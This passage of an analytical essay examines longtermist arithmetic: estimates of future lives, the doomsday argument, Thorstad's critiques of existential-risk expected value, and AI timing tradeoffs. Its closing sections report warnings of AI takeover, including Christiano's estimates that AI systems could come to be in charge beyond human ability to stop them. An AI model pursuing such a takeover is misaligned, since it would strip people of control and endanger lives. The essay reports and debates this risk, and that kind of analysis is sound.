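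Newberry's central result is about 10^30 lives. He omits the probabilities behind it from the report and invites readers to enter their own in an online model. The result is surprisingly low given his table. If the affectable universe could hold 10^45 biological lives, an average of 10^30 implies at most a one in a quadrillion chance of settling it. Yet Newberry writes that it would be "unduly sceptical" to consider intergalactic travel close to impossible. Even a one in a billion chance would raise the average to 10^36.

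The pessimistic result is wrong in the other direction. Newberry imagines a reader who gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of filling the Solar System and no chance of going further, and who expects a trillionth of its resources to go to digital minds. According to the report, this reader should expect 10^28 lives. But a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10^27 lives gives an average of only 10^23, and the digital minds add almost nothing. The model may draw its inputs from wide ranges whose averages are higher than the figures in the report, but Newberry does not explain the difference. An average of 10^23 would still be a billion times what he expects from Earth alone, so his broad conclusion holds, though the particular exponents deserve little trust.

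### The doomsday argument

Newberry also answers the doomsday argument, an objection that would undercut all of these averages. If everyone who will ever live is listed in order of birth, the argument goes, we are unlikely to be very near the beginning, with only a 5 percent chance of being in the first 5 percent. Since about 117 billion people have been born so far, we could then be 95 percent confident that the final total will be below 2.3 trillion.

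He replies that many philosophers reject the argument. Some hold that our existence is evidence for a large total, since more people means more chances to be one of them, and that this evidence exactly cancels the doomsday effect. He adds that the argument gives only a starting point, which other evidence can change.

His remaining reply is that the doomsday argument itself implies an infinite expected population. The chance that the final total is more than *k* times the number of births so far is 1 in *k*, which shrinks too slowly for the average to be finite. But this holds only if the population has no maximum. With a maximum of 10^58 lives, the average is 117 billion × (1 + ln(10^58 ÷ 117 billion)), or about 13 trillion, which is less than Newberry's estimate for Earth alone. Someone who accepts the doomsday argument therefore needs strong independent evidence for space settlement before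 expecting close to 10^30 lives.

### Would the simulated lives count, and would they be good?

We can estimate from a civilisation's computing power how many brain simulations it could run, but not whether the simulations would feel anything. Newberry supports the prospect of digital people with surveys of AI researchers, including one from 2016 in which researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. AI has since advanced much faster than those researchers expected. As he acknowledges, though, a capable machine need not be a person in any moral sense, so even rapid progress in AI is weak evidence that digital people will exist.

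Doubt about whether digital minds would be conscious lowers the expected number of future lives surprisingly little. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they would be conscious should divide 10^58 by ten, which leaves 10^57. Only someone who is practically certain that computers can't be conscious has to fall back on the estimate of 10^35 biological lives.

A human life may not be the right unit either. Newberry assumes that "human-life-equivalents" will remain meaningful over billions of years. A commenter on *How big is the cosmic endowment?* points out that digital beings might be practically immortal, copy themselves at will or live in swarms in which no individual matters much on its own. A count of human lives would then be a poor measure of such a future's value.

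Bostrom also assumes that the lives he counts would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that lives today usually are, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide decent conditions. But it might not do so. For example, Bostrom and colleagues later wrote that in a fiercely competitive economy, places that protected digital workers from mistreatment might lose out to places that did not. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pictures the happiness of each of the 10^58 lives as a teardrop of joy. Together the teardrops would refill Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia, and he adds that it is really important to make sure they are tears of joy.

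## From a large number to a priority

A count of potential lives does not settle what anyone should do. To get from the number to a priority, longtermists need some further premises:

1. Future lives count as much as present ones, and more good lives make the world better.
2. There could be very many future lives.
3. Extinction would prevent all of them.
4. People alive today can make extinction less likely.
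5. Making extinction even slightly less likely therefore has enormous expected value.

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Bostrom's moral premise in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* is that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when the person lives or whether they will exist anyway.

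Suppose that 100 trillion people will live if humanity survives, as in Roser's scenario, and that some project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million:

100 trillion lives × 1/1,000,000 = 100 million expected lives

The project will almost certainly make no difference, but on average it does as much good as saving 100 million people. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate that bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000. At that price, saving 100 million people would cost $500 billion, so the project would do more good per dollar than bed nets if it cost less than that. If only 26 billion more people will be born, as in the low-fertility projections, the project saves 34,000 lives on average, including those of people alive now, and would have to cost less than $170 million to do better than bed nets. Whether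 it should be a priority therefore also depends on its cost, which is usually harder to estimate than the number of lives.

### Safety before speed

Bostrom (2003) concludes in *Astronomical Waste* that a large potential future makes safety far more important than speed. He reasons that every delay in settling the stars loses potential lives, but that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Rational Animations repeated the comparison in its first film on longtermism.

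If a settled civilisation would last a billion years and produce the same value each year, starting 10 million years late loses 1 percent of the total. Raising the probability that it exists at all by one percentage point gains the same amount. Realistic delays are much shorter. A ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million, so any reduction in risk of more than that would justify it. The argument also holds without space settlement, because over 800,000 years on Earth a percentage point is still worth 8,000 years.

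This assumes that waiting is not itself dangerous. If other risks add up to 1 percent a century, a decade's delay adds about a tenth of a percentage point of risk, and the loss from that added risk is 100,000 times the loss from the delay alone. So a good case for faster progress would also have to be about safety.

### Ord's one in six, and the place of AI

To illustrate expected value, the same film multiplies the number of future lives by a "16% probability of human extinction", which it credits to Toby Ord. That misstates his estimate. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. This includes extinction, but also disasters such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. People might live on for a very long time after such a disaster, but the film's calculation would count all their lives as lost. The calculation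 also uses the total risk, whereas the value of a project depends on how much it reduces that risk.

Other estimates are easy to confuse with Ord's. *High risk, low reward*, another paper by Thorstad, reports that participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median 19 percent chance of extinction by 2100. It also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave a 50 percent chance that civilisation would collapse by then. All these figures are personal judgements, and they are not about the same event.

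Longtermists consider AI when they ask which risks to reduce. Ord separately estimated a one in ten chance of catastrophe from AI that does not share human values, which is more than half of his total. In the article that Helps linked to, Roser writes that besides nuclear weapons, the two major risks that worry him are AI and pandemics, especially engineered ones. He thinks either technology could cause a catastrophe by accident or as a weapon. The link is not evidence that Primer's video discusses AI.

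In its August 2022 film, Rational Animations uses AI mainly as a reason to think that people alive now have unusual influence. It suggests that transformative AI could make economic growth explode, then argues that even today's growth can't last. At 2 percent a year, the economy would be 10^86 times larger in ten thousand years, which is far more output than the atoms within reach could plausibly support. Rational Animations concludes that the present must be a short and unusual period, and that its technologies might destroy humanity or fix humanity's values for a long time.

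### When the danger comes back

The figure of 100 million lives assumes that if humanity avoids extinction now, it will last another 800,000 years. Thorstad objects that other dangers would follow. Suppose that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so the expected number of further centuries is

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

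If the risk of extinction per century, *r*, is small, humanity can expect about 1/*r* more centuries. At a risk of 1 percent a century, it can expect 99 more, and at 20 percent, only four.

Suppose someone halves this century's risk, from 20 percent to 10 percent, but cannot change later risks. If humanity survives the century, the expected total is five centuries, including this one. Today's expected total therefore rises from 4 centuries (0.8 × 5) to 4.5 (0.9 × 5). If the risk were 2 percent per century, halving it for this century would also gain half a century, from 49 to 49.5. Removing this century's risk entirely would gain only one century in either case.

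With Roser's 125 million births a year, the one-in-a-million project looks like this:

| Extinction risk per century | Expected further centuries | Expected lives from the project |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4 | 62,500 |
| 1 percent | 99 | 1.25 million |
| 0.1 percent | 999 | 12.5 million |
| None for 800,000 years | 8,000 | 100 million |

In Thorstad's model, a given reduction in existential risk is worth less when the risk is very high, because something else will probably soon destroy the world it saves. People who think the risk is very high usually draw the opposite conclusion, that reducing it is more important.

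Thorstad makes the same criticism of Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom gets this figure by multiplying the reduction by 10^16 future lives on Earth. Thorstad accepts the multiplication but thinks it is misleading to call the reduction small. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk has to stay below about two in a million per century, which is 100,000 times lower than 20 percent per century. People alive today have little control over the risks of distant centuries.

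The correction can change practical decisions. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to lower the risk of extinction from biological disasters by 1 percent of its current level. On their most pessimistic estimate of that risk, the programme costs between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. If, as Thorstad assumes, the total extinction risk is 20 percent a century and the programme helps only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If the total risk is 1 percent a century, the programme costs $50 or less, which is again below the charities' figure.

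Thorstad also objects that longtermists often assume people will fill whatever space they have. On Earth, low fertility is the main reason for doubt, but he finds a similar problem with settling other stars. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending on survival beats spending on health if extinction risk is below about 1.3 percent a century. When Thorstad adds the assumption that settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, the risk has to be below about 0.15 percent a century.

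### If the danger passes

The best reply to Thorstad's argument is that risk may not stay constant. Many longtermists think humanity is in a "time of perils", when it has dangerous technologies but hasn't yet learned to manage them. If the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the perilous period lasts ten centuries, the gain falls to 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, the gain is only 0.1 centuries. Thorstad compares this with facing a 20 percent chance of death every day. Someone who faced it for a weekend should try hard to survive, but someone who faced it for a year would almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

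Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly, because new technology created most of the risk and more new technology will come. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would make extinction thousands of times less likely. A model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more definite reason: richer societies gain less from further consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that technology causes more of the risk than consumption does, and that real societies may not spend their money as sensibly as the model assumes.

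*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that even a modest chance of lasting safety is enough to make avoiding today's danger much more valuable. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that near-perfect safety is possible, and a 10 percent chance that humanity would reach it after avoiding today's danger. Avoiding that danger is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if both were certain. In the example above, the project would still be worth a million lives, 16 times as many as under a constant risk of 20 percent.

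This reply seems right to me, but it changes the argument. A commenter on the reply points out that longtermists now also need to claim that technology could remove nearly all risk, which makes longtermism less attractive to people who doubt that superintelligence is possible. AI is the usual candidate for such a technology, and *High risk, low reward* deliberately leaves that possibility aside. Another commenter suggests that spreading across many star systems could make humanity safe, because a disaster would be unlikely to destroy all of them.

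### Very small chances

With large enough numbers, expected value can favour almost any gamble. Bostrom gives a 1 percent chance to his estimate of 10^52 digital lives and considers lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point:

10^52 lives × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30 expected lives

He gives the result as 10^20, which is ten billion times too low, but either number is vastly larger than today's population. By this reasoning, one should make that tiny reduction rather than save a billion people for certain. Many philosophers call such reasoning fanatical and take its conclusion as a sign that it is flawed.

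The EA Forum reply to Thorstad goes further and argues that there is some chance of creating infinitely many happy minds. A commenter answers that every option would then have infinite expected value, because this chance remains whatever anyone does. If so, expected value could no longer help anyone choose between them.

A more moderate defence is that the chances need not be tiny. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. One person's donation is very unlikely to decide whether humanity survives, but a single vote is also very unlikely to decide an election, and many people together might lower the risk by whole percentage points. People also take one-in-a-million chances seriously when they fasten a seat belt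 for a long drive. The objection is therefore much stronger against Bostrom's example than against the one with 100 trillion lives.

### Knowing what will help

Other critics doubt that anyone can foresee effects on the distant future. Rational Animations answers with its historical precedents and a test. It suggests that an action is a good bet if it turns out well in far more possible futures than it turns out badly. Replacing fossil fuels passes this test because it saves lives now, whatever happens later. Rational Animations adds that people all over the world can communicate almost instantly, which people around different stars could not, so a small group can now influence all of humanity in a way that may never be possible again.

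The precedents are weak evidence, because Franklin's funds lasted 200 years rather than a million and the film's examples are chosen from plans that worked. The test is better, but it counts futures without measuring how good or bad they are. An action that helps slightly in 99 futures and ends civilisation in the hundredth would pass the test.

Preventing extinction avoids much of the problem, because we only need to know that a danger exists now and that something would reduce it, rather than predict a chain of events over thousands of years. Even that can be hard to know. Technology for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also direct them towards it, and Ord thinks developing such technology might do more harm than good. Thorstad adds that if researchers overlooked three important factors in their models, they have probably overlooked others. This is a good reason to distrust precise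 estimates, though we can't tell from it whether they are too high or too low.

### Survival or a better future

Under premise 3, extinction is a loss, which is true only if the future would be good. Bostrom's rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. But some of those outcomes could be far better than others.

MacAskill has since put more weight on this difference. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series for the research group Forethought, he supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving the century and that, if it does, the future will be only 10 percent as good as it could be. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much.

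The comparison covers the size of the two problems, but improving the future may be much harder than ensuring survival, and it requires changes that last. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make them last by locking in the values and institutions of whoever controls it, which could also make the future go badly. AI therefore matters to both approaches, but preventing extinction alone would not necessarily make the future good.

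### If creating people is not a benefit

The size of the future makes no difference to someone who rejects the first premise. On a person-affecting view, an act is better or worse only if it affects particular people, so creating a happy person is not in itself a benefit, and the absence of 100 trillion future lives is not in itself a loss. Some versions give weight to people who will exist whatever we do, but if humanity goes extinct there will be no such people.

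Bostrom (2003) accepts that extinction would then be bad mainly because it would cut short the lives of people already alive, by about 40 years each. He compares this loss to the losses from world poverty, hunger and disease, and concludes that preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

One reply to person-affecting views is that if creating a happy person is no benefit, it is hard to explain why creating someone who will only suffer is a harm. Another reply appeals to moral uncertainty. Someone who gives the first premise a 10 percent chance of being true could count the project as worth at least 10 million lives. But there is no agreed way to compare value between moral theories, and this method would usually favour whichever theory has the largest numbers.

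### The case from people alive today

Another argument for reducing AI risk does not depend on an estimate of the future population. Roser makes it briefly in Our World in Data's article on longtermism, writing that most of today's children can expect to see the next century, and that the major risks would be among the most pressing problems even if only the present generation counted.

Recent warnings make this argument more urgent. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI. In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He had helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he meant that AI systems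 would be in charge and ordinary people could no more stop them than they could stop the US military. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026).

Days later, Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10 percent than 1 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In the same interview, he gave no current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

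An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, though Christiano thinks many people might well die. If it killed a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, a 10 percent risk of takeover would mean 80 million expected deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would also save 80 million expected lives, worth $400 billion at $5,000 each. Lowering it by one in a million would save 8,000 expected lives, worth $40 million. Large reductions in AI risk are therefore easy to justify without counting future people, but very small ones may not be.

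But the same people might also benefit from AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would lengthen the average life unless the risk of killing everyone was above 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, that threshold would be 33 percent. When Bostrom allows for delay, he finds that waiting a few years for safety research is often best.

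The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*. A reply in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, apparently by Bostrom, says that the paper examines only one part of ethics and does not give his overall view. How long a delay is worth accepting depends enormously on whom we count. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all those deaths, then for people alive today, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 15 months. In Bostrom's 2003 calculation, which counts everyone who could ever live, the same reduction was worth a delay of 10 million years.
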